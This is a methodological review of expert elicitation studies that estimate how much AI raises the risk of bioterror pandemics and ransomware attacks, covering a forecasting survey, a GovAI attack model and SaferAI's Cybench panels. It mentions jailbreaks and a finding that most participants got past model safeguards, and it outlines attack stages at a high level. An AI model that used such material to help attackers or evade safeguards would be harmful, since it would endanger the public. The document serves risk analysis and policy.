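| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% | about 4.2 |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | about 1.3 |

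Several other capabilities raised the median by about as much as the VCT result did. The superforecasters and the experts gave similar answers, which is mildly reassuring because the two groups have different skills and probably different biases.

An annual risk of 0.3% means one such epidemic about every 330 years on average, and 1.5% means one about every 67 years. Each would kill at least 100,000 people, so the difference of 1.2 percentage points implies at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. The true number could be far higher, because a pandemic can kill millions and the respondents estimated only the probability of at least 100,000 deaths.

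The ratio of five compares two medians, so it isn't necessarily any expert's own risk multiplier. Suppose three experts give baselines of 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, and conditional estimates of 1.5%, 0.3% and 2%. The medians are 0.3% and 1.5%, a ratio of five, even though two of the three experts think the test result makes no difference. The real answers were probably more consistent. To check, one would calculate each respondent's multiplier and take the median.

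TIME calls the figures averages, which can differ greatly from medians when the probabilities are this small. If 45 experts said 0.3% and one said 30%, the median would be 0.3% but the average would be about 0.95%, roughly three times as high. The median keeps one extreme estimate from distorting the result, but it also ignores how high that estimate is, and the person who gave it might know something the others don't.

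The medians also don't show how far the experts disagreed. The 95% intervals in the institute's chart indicate only how much the median might have differed with another sample of experts. The spread of individual answers can be much wider. The later survey by Parry and colleagues used a slightly broader definition of the harm and took place after o3 had matched the virologists. Its median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more.

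### The forecast that failed first

Most experts thought the capabilities in the scenarios would arrive between 2030 and 2040. Most of the panel chose a date after 2030 for the VCT capability. The institute and SecureBio then compared o3 with the teams of virologists and found that it already matched the best of them. The institute thinks another capability, strong performance on long-form questions about creating a biological threat, had probably also arrived.

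When the survey was running, OpenAI had already released o1, the model before o3, and o1 later turned out to do better than 89% of individual virologists. But respondents couldn't look up that result, because SecureBio didn't publish it until April. Not knowing the team score may also have misled them. A respondent who expected a team of specialists to get 80% of the questions right had good reason to choose a date after 2030, and their main mistake was overestimating virologists. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the second capability also seems to have come early. The institute concludes that the experts were underestimating current models.

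A wrong date doesn't by itself refute the 1.5% estimate, because respondents could misjudge when AI would match the top team and still be right about the risk once it did. But the two forecasts are connected. A respondent who expected the match in 2032 had to imagine it happening by early 2026, about six years ahead of schedule. Her conditional estimate would therefore reflect faster AI progress in general as well as the tested skill. Her late date does at least make a fivefold rise in her risk estimate possible, since a rise that large requires her to give the scenario no more than a 20% chance.

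When the news came, she could interpret it in two ways. AI might be years further along than she had believed, in which case 1.5% might still be about right. Or the test might be easier for a language model than she had assumed, so that a high score meant less than she had thought. The trial by Hong and colleagues favours the second interpretation, because models from mid-2025 gave beginners no clear advantage in completing the core laboratory tasks. But if she had misjudged AI in general, her baseline for 2028 was probably too low as well. An informed estimate might well have been between 0.3% and 1.5%, though the survey results aren't enough to determine where in that range.

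The 1.5% was the experts' answer to a hypothetical question, and they didn't expect the hypothetical to come true for years. When TIME reported the study in July 2025, its headline presented the figure as a current estimate, saying that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The article adds that forecasts of very rare events are hard to get right and that the panel had misjudged the pace of AI. It also quotes Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, as saying that near-term AI capabilities could "meaningfully increase the risk", a more modest claim that the survey supports. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the same experts again, to see whether they would raise their estimates as they had said they would.

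### The safeguard estimates

The researchers also asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, and to estimate the risk with and without two kinds of protective measures. The first kind would require leading models to be proprietary, meaning that nobody outside the company could download their weights, and to have protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The second would legally require companies in the major economies that sell custom-made DNA and other nucleic acids to check both their customers and their orders. When TIME's article appeared, these companies had no legal obligation to screen the genetic codes that customers sent them.

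In the 50% case, the two kinds of measures together reduced the median from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the rise above the baseline. In the 10% case, the estimate also returned to near the baseline.

These figures are encouraging and probably the most useful part of the survey for a government, which can require screening but can't stop a model from learning virology. They assume closed weights as well as jailbreak protections and DNA screening, but the institute's list of key findings leaves out closed weights, which appear only in the fuller description of the scenario. A country that required screening while equally capable models were free to download would not meet the experts' conditions for the 0.4% figure.

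The figure also depends on how well respondents thought the safeguards would work. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their participants who used AI models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. The tasks were benchmark questions, and many may not have looked dangerous enough for a model to refuse, so the 89.6% probably exaggerates how easily a would-be attacker could get help with a weapon. Even so, an expert who assumed nearly unbreakable safeguards was assuming better ones than the models of 2025 had.

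The scenario is also ambiguous, because AI would no longer enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus if the safeguards worked. Respondents had to decide whether the 50% referred to what models could do without the safeguards or to what people had already learned from them before the safeguards were introduced. The measures look much more effective in the first case than in the second, where the knowledge has already spread and only the DNA screening could still stop people from making the virus.

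DNA screening would also hinder attackers who never use AI, so we cannot conclude from the 0.4% estimate that the measures cancel nearly all of AI's contribution. Suppose that, without the new AI capability, screening would lower the baseline risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. With screening in place, AI would then still double the risk, from 0.2% to 0.4%. To separate the two effects, the organisers would need an estimate of the risk with screening but without the capability.

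### What the direct format gains and loses

The main advantage of asking directly is speed. Respondents give only one number for each scenario, so a single survey could cover a baseline, thirteen capabilities, several safeguards and a set of arrival dates. All the risk estimates are probabilities of the same harm in the same year, so a reader can directly compare the estimate for a test score with the estimate for a screening law. Experts can also use knowledge that no list of stages would include, such as a sense of how often laboratory projects fail for reasons nobody wrote down.

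The comparison between influenza and the VCT shows its weakness. A world in which AI lets half of all non-experts make a living virus seems far more dangerous than one in which a model does very well on a troubleshooting test, and AI that could do the first could probably also do the second. Yet the median expert put the risk at 1.25% for influenza and 1.5% for the test. The difference may be noise, since people tend to choose round numbers for such small probabilities. Respondents may also have thought that people have some immunity to influenza, while a model with top marks in virology might help with worse pathogens. Or they may have taken the VCT result as a sign of faster AI progress in general. The two medians are consistent with all three explanations, each of which would lead to a different view of what to do.

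The same problem arises when an outsider disagrees with the panel. In April 2025, AI Frontiers published a commentary arguing that AI models had raised biological risk by orders of magnitude, because skills once limited to a few hundred virologists from top programmes could now reach hundreds of millions of users. If risk grew in proportion to the number of people with access to the knowledge, it would have risen about a millionfold. The experts' estimate of a fivefold rise implies that they thought other barriers mattered far more, or that troubleshooting advice was never as scarce as the commentary assumed. They were surely right that the increase isn't proportional, since most users don't want to harm anyone and a chatbot doesn't supply a laboratory. But the survey's medians don't show which barrier the experts were relying on, so nobody can check whether it still exists.

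In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call it an open question how benchmark performance translates into changes in real-world risk. Both work at SecureBio, and Donoughe also co-wrote the survey. The 1.5% is therefore best read as a record of what a group of informed people believed about that question in early 2025.

Such a record can miss that two experts gave the same estimate for different reasons. For example, two hypothetical experts both expect one serious attempt at a biological attack every ten years, with a 3% chance of success, which gives a baseline risk of 0.3% a year. The first thinks that AI at the level of the top virologists would raise the chance of success to 15%. The second thinks the chance would stay at 3%, but that AI would persuade more people to try, leading to an attempt every two years. Both therefore put the yearly risk with AI at 1.5%. After reading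 the trial by Hong and colleagues, the first should lower her estimate, because the trial bears on whether AI helps beginners succeed. The second has much less reason to change his, because he was worried about the number of attempts. To distinguish these views, organisers have to ask about attempts and success separately, as Righetti did when he built a model of the attack.

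## Asking through a model of the attack: the GovAI bioterrorism study

Righetti, working at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, split the risk of a biological attack into six quantities and multiplied them together. He then asked 11 reviewers to estimate the same quantities, showed them the overall risk their answers implied, and let them override it. By his own estimates, two test results would together raise the annual risk from 0.15% to 1.05%, about sevenfold. The main advantage of such a model is that readers can see where the rise comes from. In this case, only about a third comes from what the laboratory test measures.

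### Six quantities and two tests

The model covers lone attackers, meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who don't take orders from a state or terrorist organisation. The harm is an epidemic that such an attacker starts on purpose and that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti leaves out states, larger groups and diseases such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person, so he suggests treating his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. The six quantities are:

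- the number of people who have the relevant education and can afford the equipment
- the share of them who could make a virus like influenza in a working laboratory
- the share of those who would also succeed in the real world, where they would have to obtain materials, avoid the police and release the virus
- the chance that such a person tries in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
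- the number of deaths if it does

Multiplying the first five gives the annual risk of an epidemic, and including the sixth gives expected deaths. Because skill varies so much with training, Righetti does the calculation separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else, and adds the results.

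The evidence for these quantities is very uneven. American degree statistics give a fair idea of how many people have the education. For laboratory skill, Righetti relied partly on error rates from other kinds of work. If an expert makes a mistake in 16% of steps, a standard figure for complex tasks, they will complete a 14-step procedure without a mistake 9% of the time. At the 3% error rate of surgeons, the figure is 65%. To estimate how often people would try, he looked at rare acts of violence such as plots to assassinate American presidents, of which he counted 32 since the Second World War. He estimated 0.03 attempts a year per million science graduates, but thought the true rate could be ten times lower or higher.

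The condition combines two hypothetical trials. In the laboratory trial, 100 science graduates have three months and $100,000 to make a virus about as complex as influenza. All of them have the internet. Some also use the best AI models of early 2026, in versions that don't refuse dangerous questions, while the others have only models of 2023 quality. The better models have to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%, and another team has to replicate the result. In the planning trial, science graduates spend two weeks writing an attack plan with AI, and judges appointed by the US national security community have to give the plans an average score of 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier RAND study.

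The definition of the laboratory trial excludes AI that could replace a top machine-learning engineer. This sensible precaution limits how much can be inferred from the result about AI in general. Such inferences would otherwise inflate the conditional estimate. The condition is also some way from anything observed so far, since AI gave beginners no clear advantage in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

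In the reviewers' instructions, "baseline" means the risk without further AI progress. The baseline in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey already included whatever progress respondents expected, so the fivefold rise in that survey and the sevenfold rise in this study are not comparable.

### Working through the table

The table below uses the central values from Righetti's summary. Where an arrow separates two figures, the first is the baseline and the second is the value given both test results.

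| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | |
| Would also succeed in the real world | 67% | 33% | 33% | |
| People able to carry out the attack | 20,100 → 40,200 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 | 152,100 → 1,426,200 |
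| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | |
| Annual risk of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% | 0.17% → 1.38% |

The totals are 0.17% and about 1.4%, compared with the 0.15% and 1.05% that Righetti reports.

They also depend on correcting a label. The summary describes the 67%, 33% and 33% as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the text defines them as the share who succeed. A later table labels similar figures as a success rate, and the text says PhDs have the higher rate because they can give more convincing reasons for their orders. The baseline total is 0.17% under either reading, because if the figures were failure rates, fewer PhDs but more of the others would succeed. But the conditional risk would then be 2.4% instead of 1.4%, and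 the number of capable people would be about 2.8 million instead of 1.4 million. Righetti reports 981,000, so the label must be wrong.

Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the summary and the detailed tables. In the detailed tables, real-world success is 65% for PhDs and 26% for the other two groups, and the baseline laboratory success of everyone else is 0.05%. With those inputs, the totals are 0.15% and 1.1%. The last small difference probably arises because Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing every quantity at random from its range, and reported the middle result. When the ranges are wide and lopsided, that result can differ from the product of the central values.

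A more important inconsistency is that Righetti says in the text that he raised the real-world success rate of the less trained groups to 50%, but that figure appears in neither table. Using it would give about 0.2% and 2%, nearly double his reported conditional risk.

The reported figures are also medians, which can be misleading when the uncertainty is this large. Someone who thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% should put the chance of an epidemic next year at 1%, the mean of the two. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and 0.15% to 12.75% if the condition is met. If his uncertainty is roughly log-normal (a bell curve on a scale of multiples), the means are about 0.35% and 2.6%. The ratio between them is still about seven, but each mean is more than twice the corresponding median.

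The effect on deaths is larger. Righetti reports a rise from 2,000 to 14,000 expected deaths a year, and values the extra 12,000 at about $100 billion. These figures are also medians. An average epidemic in his model kills 2.5 million people, so with the mean risks above, the increase would be more than 50,000 deaths a year. His headline figure largely leaves out the extremes, although he warned his reviewers that most of the expected damage might come from them.

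### Where the increase comes from

At baseline, PhDs account for about 70% of the risk, although the other two groups outnumber them by more than a thousand to one. If the condition is met, science graduates account for 63%. The laboratory trial measures only one of the changes behind this shift. The next table adds the changes one at a time.

| Changes from the baseline | Annual risk |
|---|---|
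| None | 0.17% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| PhDs' laboratory success also doubles, and everyone else's rises tenfold | 0.81% |
| Science graduates and everyone else also become twice as likely to try | 1.38% |

The trial result adds 0.4 percentage points, a third of the total rise. Righetti made the other changes by judgement, reasoning that a model able to teach science graduates would also help PhDs, and that more people would attempt something they thought they could do. Both assumptions are plausible, but a laboratory trial can't confirm either.

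The assumption about willingness matters most, but only in combination with the others. Without any gain in skill, doubling the attempts would raise the risk only from 0.17% to 0.23%. Once AI has increased the number of capable people, the same doubling adds almost 0.6 percentage points. Righetti's simulations showed the same pattern. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised science graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised their attempts to one per million, but exceeded 100,000 when he did both. A government trying to reduce its uncertainty might therefore learn more from intelligence about who is interested in such attacks than from another laboratory trial.

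The 11% is also questionable, because the trial's participants are paid for succeeding and have three months to do it. Righetti estimates that only 32% of attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and 4% for two years. If hardly anyone succeeds in less than three months, about a third of those who last that long would have to succeed for the whole group's success rate to reach 11%. Some attackers would keep going for a year and do better than the trial's participants, and AI might also encourage people to persist. Even so, using the trial's 10 points in the model without adjustment probably overstates the effect on real attackers.

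Passing the planning test changes nothing in the table, because Righetti assumes that two effects cancel. At baseline, the few science graduates who can make the virus are unusually able, and probably better than most at avoiding detection. The people who can make it only with AI are more ordinary and would make more mistakes, but AI would also help them plan. This is a reasonable guess, but it means a developer can't use the table to work out how much the risk would fall if its model helped with laboratory work but refused to help with planning.

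### What the reviewers did

Righetti recruited six experts he could easily reach, choosing them partly because their published views differed. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended five superforecasters who had given high-quality answers in its survey, and Righetti didn't know their views. The experts received $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each for about five hours of work in March and April 2025.

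The reviewers read a draft that contained both the evidence and Righetti's estimates, and entered their own numbers in an interactive version of the model. For each quantity and each group of people, they gave a 5th and a 95th percentile, which are values that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of exceeding. They then saw the totals these ranges implied and gave a final 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each outcome. Righetti then circulated a summary of the answers and reasons, pointed out clear errors, and let everyone revise their answers, much as in a Delphi study.

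The instructions allowed two to four hours for the baseline, which assumed no further AI progress, and about 30 minutes for the AI scenarios. The reviewers therefore spent much less time on the change that the study was about than on the baseline.

The next table compares the results, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. Each figure for the reviewers is the median of their answers.

| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six experts |
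|---|---|---|---|
| Annual risk at baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Annual risk if both tests are passed | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year at baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Expected deaths a year if both tests are passed | 14,000 (1,000–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

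The experts' medians imply a threefold rise in risk, less than half of Righetti's sevenfold rise. This seems to be mainly because they expected AI to create fewer capable people. Their median number rose from 75,000 to 350,000, and his from 89,000 to 981,000. The superforecasters' median baseline can't have been much above 0.1%, since the median for all 11 lies between the two groups' medians. But their range for how often science graduates would attempt an attack was about three times as high as Righetti's.

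The experts' estimates of deaths don't fit their estimates of risk. The risk triples, but expected deaths rise by only 40%, which would imply that AI-assisted epidemics kill fewer than half as many people each. Probably none of the experts believed that, and the mismatch more likely comes from comparing medians.

In another scenario, AI also helps experts design a virus that most judges on a panel consider comparable to COVID-19. The experts' median estimate of the risk rose only slightly, to 0.8% a year, but expected deaths rose to 68,000. Righetti's own estimates were 1.3% and 52,000. In his model, most of the extra harm comes from deadlier epidemics, and a smaller part from a higher chance that a release spreads.

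Uncertainty grew with each stage of the calculation. The high end of the median reviewer's range was about 10 times the low end for the number of capable people, 100 times for the risk of an epidemic, and 1,000 times for expected deaths. Some growth is unavoidable, because every extra quantity brings its own uncertainty. If three independent, log-normal quantities each have a range whose high end is 10 times its low end, the high end of the range for their product is about 54 times the low end (10 to the power of √3). Multiplying all the low values together and all the high values together would give a factor of 1,000, which is too wide because the three quantities are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction.

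The individual answers varied even more, and in several cases two reviewers' ranges for the same quantity didn't overlap. A model at least helps people see which disagreements matter. Four reviewers argued that people with technical training are less likely to become radicalised, for instance because they tend to be better off, while two argued the opposite. Righetti assumed that PhDs are ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt an attack. If the two rates were equal, the baseline in the worked table would fall from 0.17% to 0.06% and the multiplier would rise from 8 to about 18, but the conditional risk would fall only from 1.4% to 1.2%. The dispute therefore greatly affects the multiplier but has little effect on the estimated risk after the tests.

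### Overriding the total

Righetti let reviewers depart from the model because multiplying estimates for many stages tends to produce a total that is too low, a bias known as the multiple-stage fallacy. People estimate the chance that a typical person would pass each stage, and forget that anyone who has passed the earlier stages is more likely than a typical person to pass the next.

For example, he thought that about 20% of ordinary novices would succeed in the real world, but that 50% of novices skilled enough to have made the virus would. If 1% of novices can make it, 0.5% pass both stages. A reviewer who used the 20% figure would get 0.2%, and a few more errors of that kind could make the final total ten times too low.

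Some reviewers found it hard to correct for this. One said that success in the laboratory and success in the real world were "too intertwined" to separate. Another wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". The final question gives these reviewers a chance to notice if the total is far from what they believe. Several reviewers changed the total, although Righetti concluded that the model generally approximated their final views well.

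A reviewer who overrides the model's 0.1% with 0.5% on instinct has gone back to answering the direct question, and the stages no longer explain her answer. She may have spotted a real flaw, such as a route to an epidemic that the model omits, or she may just find 0.1% uncomfortably low. Righetti handled this well by publishing the implied and final figures side by side. It would be better still to ask anyone who changes the total which stage they think is wrong, so that they can correct it. If they can't name one, the organisers have learned that the model is missing something or that the reviewer doesn't trust it.

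### Seeing the author's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, even with good reason to move away from it. Righetti's reviewers saw his estimate of every quantity before giving their own, and he acknowledges that he accepted some anchoring in exchange for better-informed answers. His estimates helped because few people know both how many biologists could afford a home laboratory and how often terrorists give up, and a reviewer with five hours can't research both. The draft also gave all the reviewers the same definitions.

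But it means that the similarity between the reviewers' medians and Righetti's is weak evidence that his figures are right. The 11 reviewers were informed, and some were chosen for their different views. They read the argument closely and mostly found nothing they wanted to change by a factor of ten, which is a demanding form of peer review and more than most risk estimates receive. Still, they might have reached a different figure from about 0.15% if they had worked alone. Some overlap was also very likely because the ranges cover two orders of magnitude.

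The reviewers' disagreements with the draft are more informative. If anchoring pulled them towards Righetti's numbers, their real disagreement was probably larger than it appears. The experts put the conditional risk at 0.6% after reading an argument for about 1%, and some might have gone lower without it. Three reviewers considered raising the number of attempts in the AI scenario, as the draft did, but decided against it, one because it seemed "too speculative". Without that increase, the conditional risk in the worked table falls to 0.8%, fairly close to the experts' figure.

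The Forecasting Research Institute's survey provides a little support for Righetti's estimate of 0.15%, since its respondents saw no draft. Their median was 0.3%, which Righetti says he didn't know when he arrived at his own figure. He suggests his is lower partly because he excluded laboratory accidents. But he co-wrote the survey, and used its answers about laboratory skill and persistence as evidence for his model. One of the six expert reviewers, Rocco Casagrande, also owned Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy whose 2016 study informed the estimate that 20% of releases would become epidemics. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but they mean these sources provide less independent support than their number suggests.

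Organisers could measure the anchoring. In his instructions, Righetti asked reviewers to give ten-minute "flash" estimates of the number of capable people and the likelihood of an attack after reading only the opening section. Comparing those estimates with the final ones would give some idea of how far the draft moved people, though Righetti doesn't make the comparison when he discusses the results. A stricter test would give every reviewer the case studies and statistics but show the author's estimates to only half of them. If the two halves gave similar answers, readers could put much more weight on the agreement. Halves of an 11-person panel would be too small for a reliable comparison, so the test would need a larger panel, or a shorter model that more people had time to complete.

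## Asking at several levels of one benchmark: the SaferAI cyber studies

Righetti's reviewers gave estimates for one pair of test results, so a model with different results would need a new round of estimates. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on measuring AI risk, has tried a format meant to be reusable for new models. Experts estimate the same risk factor several times, each time assuming that the hardest task a model can solve is a more difficult one from the same benchmark. Their answers form a curve relating benchmark performance to probability, which readers can use to look up an estimate for a new model as soon as its score appears.

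SaferAI's researchers have run two such studies with human experts, both on cyber attacks. In a small pilot, experts thought that a model able to solve a whole benchmark would raise a criminal group's chance of success at one stage of an attack from 25% to between 40% and 65%. Models reached that level on the benchmark about a year later.

### The Cybench pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop built around Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. In capture-the-flag competitions, teams break into deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task. AI models that fail the tasks with short solve times rarely solve those with longer ones, so the times can be used as a scale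 of difficulty.

In the scenario, a criminal group sends tailored phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500 index, installs malware, spreads through the network, and then steals from the company or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only one of the scenario's six components, the chance that the group successfully develops and deploys the malware once the phishing has worked. The organisers chose this stage because it depends on coding, which several benchmarks measure. They told the experts to assume that the group could use all the model's abilities, so the estimates don't include the chance that safeguards would stop the group.

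The organisers picked five tasks that were mainly offensive, had some connection with malware, and covered most of the range of difficulty. The fastest human teams had solved them in 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest one the model could solve. They started from a supplied baseline of 25% without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

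The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, with 15 minutes for each task. Experts spent seven and a half minutes reading a description of the task, entering a first estimate in a shared spreadsheet and noting their reasons (Investigate). They then read each other's answers and discussed them with a moderator for five minutes (Discuss), and had two and a half minutes to enter a final estimate (Estimate). The organisers combined the final answers (Aggregate). They wanted the experts to use the discussion to clear up the wording and share evidence, but acknowledge that five minutes is very little time for that.

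Of the twenty people invited, eleven accepted, but two of those couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so seven finished. The organisers discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question. The published answers contain five complete sets and two that stop after the second task, presumably from the people who left early. The table gives the average final answers from the five complete sets.

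| Fastest human solve time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (supplied baseline) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers and estimated a 30 to 35% chance of success with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and a 40 to 65% chance with a model that could solve all of Cybench. Even the lower estimate depended on who had tested the models. Cybench's creators found that none of the eight models they tested could solve a task above 11 minutes without guidance. When the British and American AI safety institutes ran some of the same models with custom software around them, the models reliably solved most tasks of up to 32 minutes.

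The five final estimates for the hardest task were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, so the 58% average at the top of the curve isn't close to anyone's answer. If Group B had supplied three of the five answers and Group A two, the average would have been about 51% without either group changing its view.

### Why the two groups disagreed

The organisers divided the experts into groups only to keep the discussions small. They put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups and included people from the public and private sectors in each, so they weren't sorting people by opinion.

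Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve complex problems. Its members thought the hardest tasks came close to real malware development. Group B argued that each task is an isolated puzzle, whereas real malware development involves many problems that affect one another. It added that few people know how to build the software that gets the most out of a model.

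The discussions probably widened the gap. While estimating the last task, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus more on whether a challenge resembled a real network and less on how hard it was. The groups' first estimates for the second task, made before either group had discussed it, already didn't overlap, ranging from 35% to 55% in Group A and from 25.1% to 30% in Group B. This could be chance, or the first discussion may have set each group's outlook. If the members of each group were mostly following a shared argument, the five sets of answers contain little more information than two would.

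The groups disagreed about the size of the inference gap. Part of the gap comes from the test, since a model that solves separate puzzles may still fail at a long job. Another part comes from the model's users, who may lack the skill it supplies but may also lack the skill to use it. An expert could believe both that criminals are poor programmers and that puzzles are weak evidence, and settle on about 50%, but none of the five did.

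Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag tasks won't narrow the gap. They recommend running uplift trials, combining tests that have unrelated weaknesses, and studying why experts disagree about whether a test is valid. An uplift trial would address both groups' arguments if the participants had roughly the skills of a criminal group and had to build something that worked as a whole. But its results would apply only to the models tested, and the curve was supposed to cover future ones.

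### What the question left open

During the workshop, the experts asked how well the company was defended, how good the average criminal group was at using language models, and how long the group had to succeed. They also asked whether the model could solve the task every time or only once, and whether it needed several attempts. The organisers noticed that people were answering with slightly different assumptions.

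Such differences can change an estimate a lot. For example, if a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. An expert who assumes that an attacker gets ten attempts is therefore estimating a different risk from one who assumes a single attempt.

The experts also doubted that solve time was a good measure of difficulty. Some tasks take a long time because they are tedious, and others because they need an obscure piece of knowledge. Two of the five experts gave a lower final estimate for the 123-minute task than for the 42-minute one. One explained that the longer task needed less creativity, so a model that could solve only the 42-minute task might be more useful for malware. This expert was judging the task rather than the model. The organisers meant a model that could solve both tasks, which could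 hardly be less useful than one that could solve only the easier task.

In its later work, SaferAI removes several of these ambiguities. It counts a model as able to solve a task only if the model succeeds at least 90% of the time. The scenario specifies the number of attackers, their budget and methods, and the victim's size and defences. The experts also get weeks instead of minutes to respond.

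### The nine-person panel

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyber attack. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of them, and language models playing the part of experts estimated it in the other eight. In the attack that the human experts assessed, a group of about ten criminals with around $1 million uses a flaw in an internet-facing system to break into a company with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The group copies the company's files, encrypts them with ransomware rented from a larger criminal operator, and demands payment.

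The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each had to estimate ten factors:

- the number of criminal groups making such attacks
- the number of attempts per group each year
- the chances of success at six stages of the attack, including getting paid
- the size of the ransom
- the cost of recovery

With five levels of difficulty for each factor, that came to 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Letting people choose a range before judging their confidence in it is supposed to reduce the common tendency to make ranges too narrow. A complete round therefore required 200 numbers, plus written reasons. There were two rounds, with an online discussion led by superforecasters in between. To save work, the organisers had left out any stage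 at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

The difficulty levels came from Cybench for some factors and from *BountyBench* (2025) for others. In BountyBench, AI agents detect, exploit or patch flaws in 25 real software systems, and the organisers used the detection tasks. BountyBench has no equivalent of Cybench's solve times, so the organisers estimated the order of difficulty. They had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result.

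The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attacks or the size of a ransom, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while quantities have no such limit.

The experts' reasons suggest that it is also harder to infer a quantity, such as the number of groups or attempts, from a coding test, because it depends on more than programming skill. Some argued that AI wouldn't create many new ransomware groups, because the main barrier is being accepted by an established operator. LockBit, once the largest operator, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that new groups could start on their own with old, publicly available ransomware code, though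 victims might not take an unknown name seriously. AI could increase the number of attempts by automating the slowest technical work, but a group that attacked more often might attract unwanted attention.

Of the probabilities the experts estimated, the chance that the victim pays was among those they disagreed about most. Several found it hard to say whether an AI system that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. One argument was that older models' abilities tended to improve together because most of those abilities came from the same general training on text. Newer training concentrates more on tasks such as mathematics and code, so a model can get much better at those without becoming more persuasive. If this is right, the same Cybench score can imply different things for models of different generations, and a curve drawn for one generation may be misleading for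 the next.

Two experts gave answers that looked odd. One gave a value only a third of the supplied baseline. Murray and colleagues suggest that this expert may have ignored the baseline, but an expert who thought the baseline was much too high would also have given a low value. The other gave the same estimate at all five levels of difficulty, which makes sense for a factor that depends mainly on the victim. Asking the experts a follow-up question would be better than treating such answers as mistakes.

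The researchers also checked whether experts expressed more uncertainty when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the stated range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened as their best guesses moved away from the average, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so at least one expert was about as confident when far from the group's average as when close to it.

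This suggests that a narrow range means something different from one expert to the next, but the calculation of total risk uses every range as stated. It doesn't prove that the expert was overconfident. Someone who has handled many ransomware cases may have good reason to stand by an unusual answer, and the whole group could be wrong.

### From the answers to a distribution of losses

For each kind of attack, the expected loss in a year is the product of the factors:

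L = N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × D

N is the number of criminal groups, A is the number of attempts per group, and D is the damage from a successful attack. Each p is the chance of passing one stage, given success at the stage before. The researchers convert each expert's best guess, range and confidence into a probability distribution for each factor. They use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, for the probabilities, and a stretched version of it for the quantities. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of L. Because all the values in a draw come from one expert, the method never combines one expert's optimism about the number of attacks with another's pessimism about defences. The spread of L also reflects disagreement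 between experts, which averaging their answers first would have hidden.

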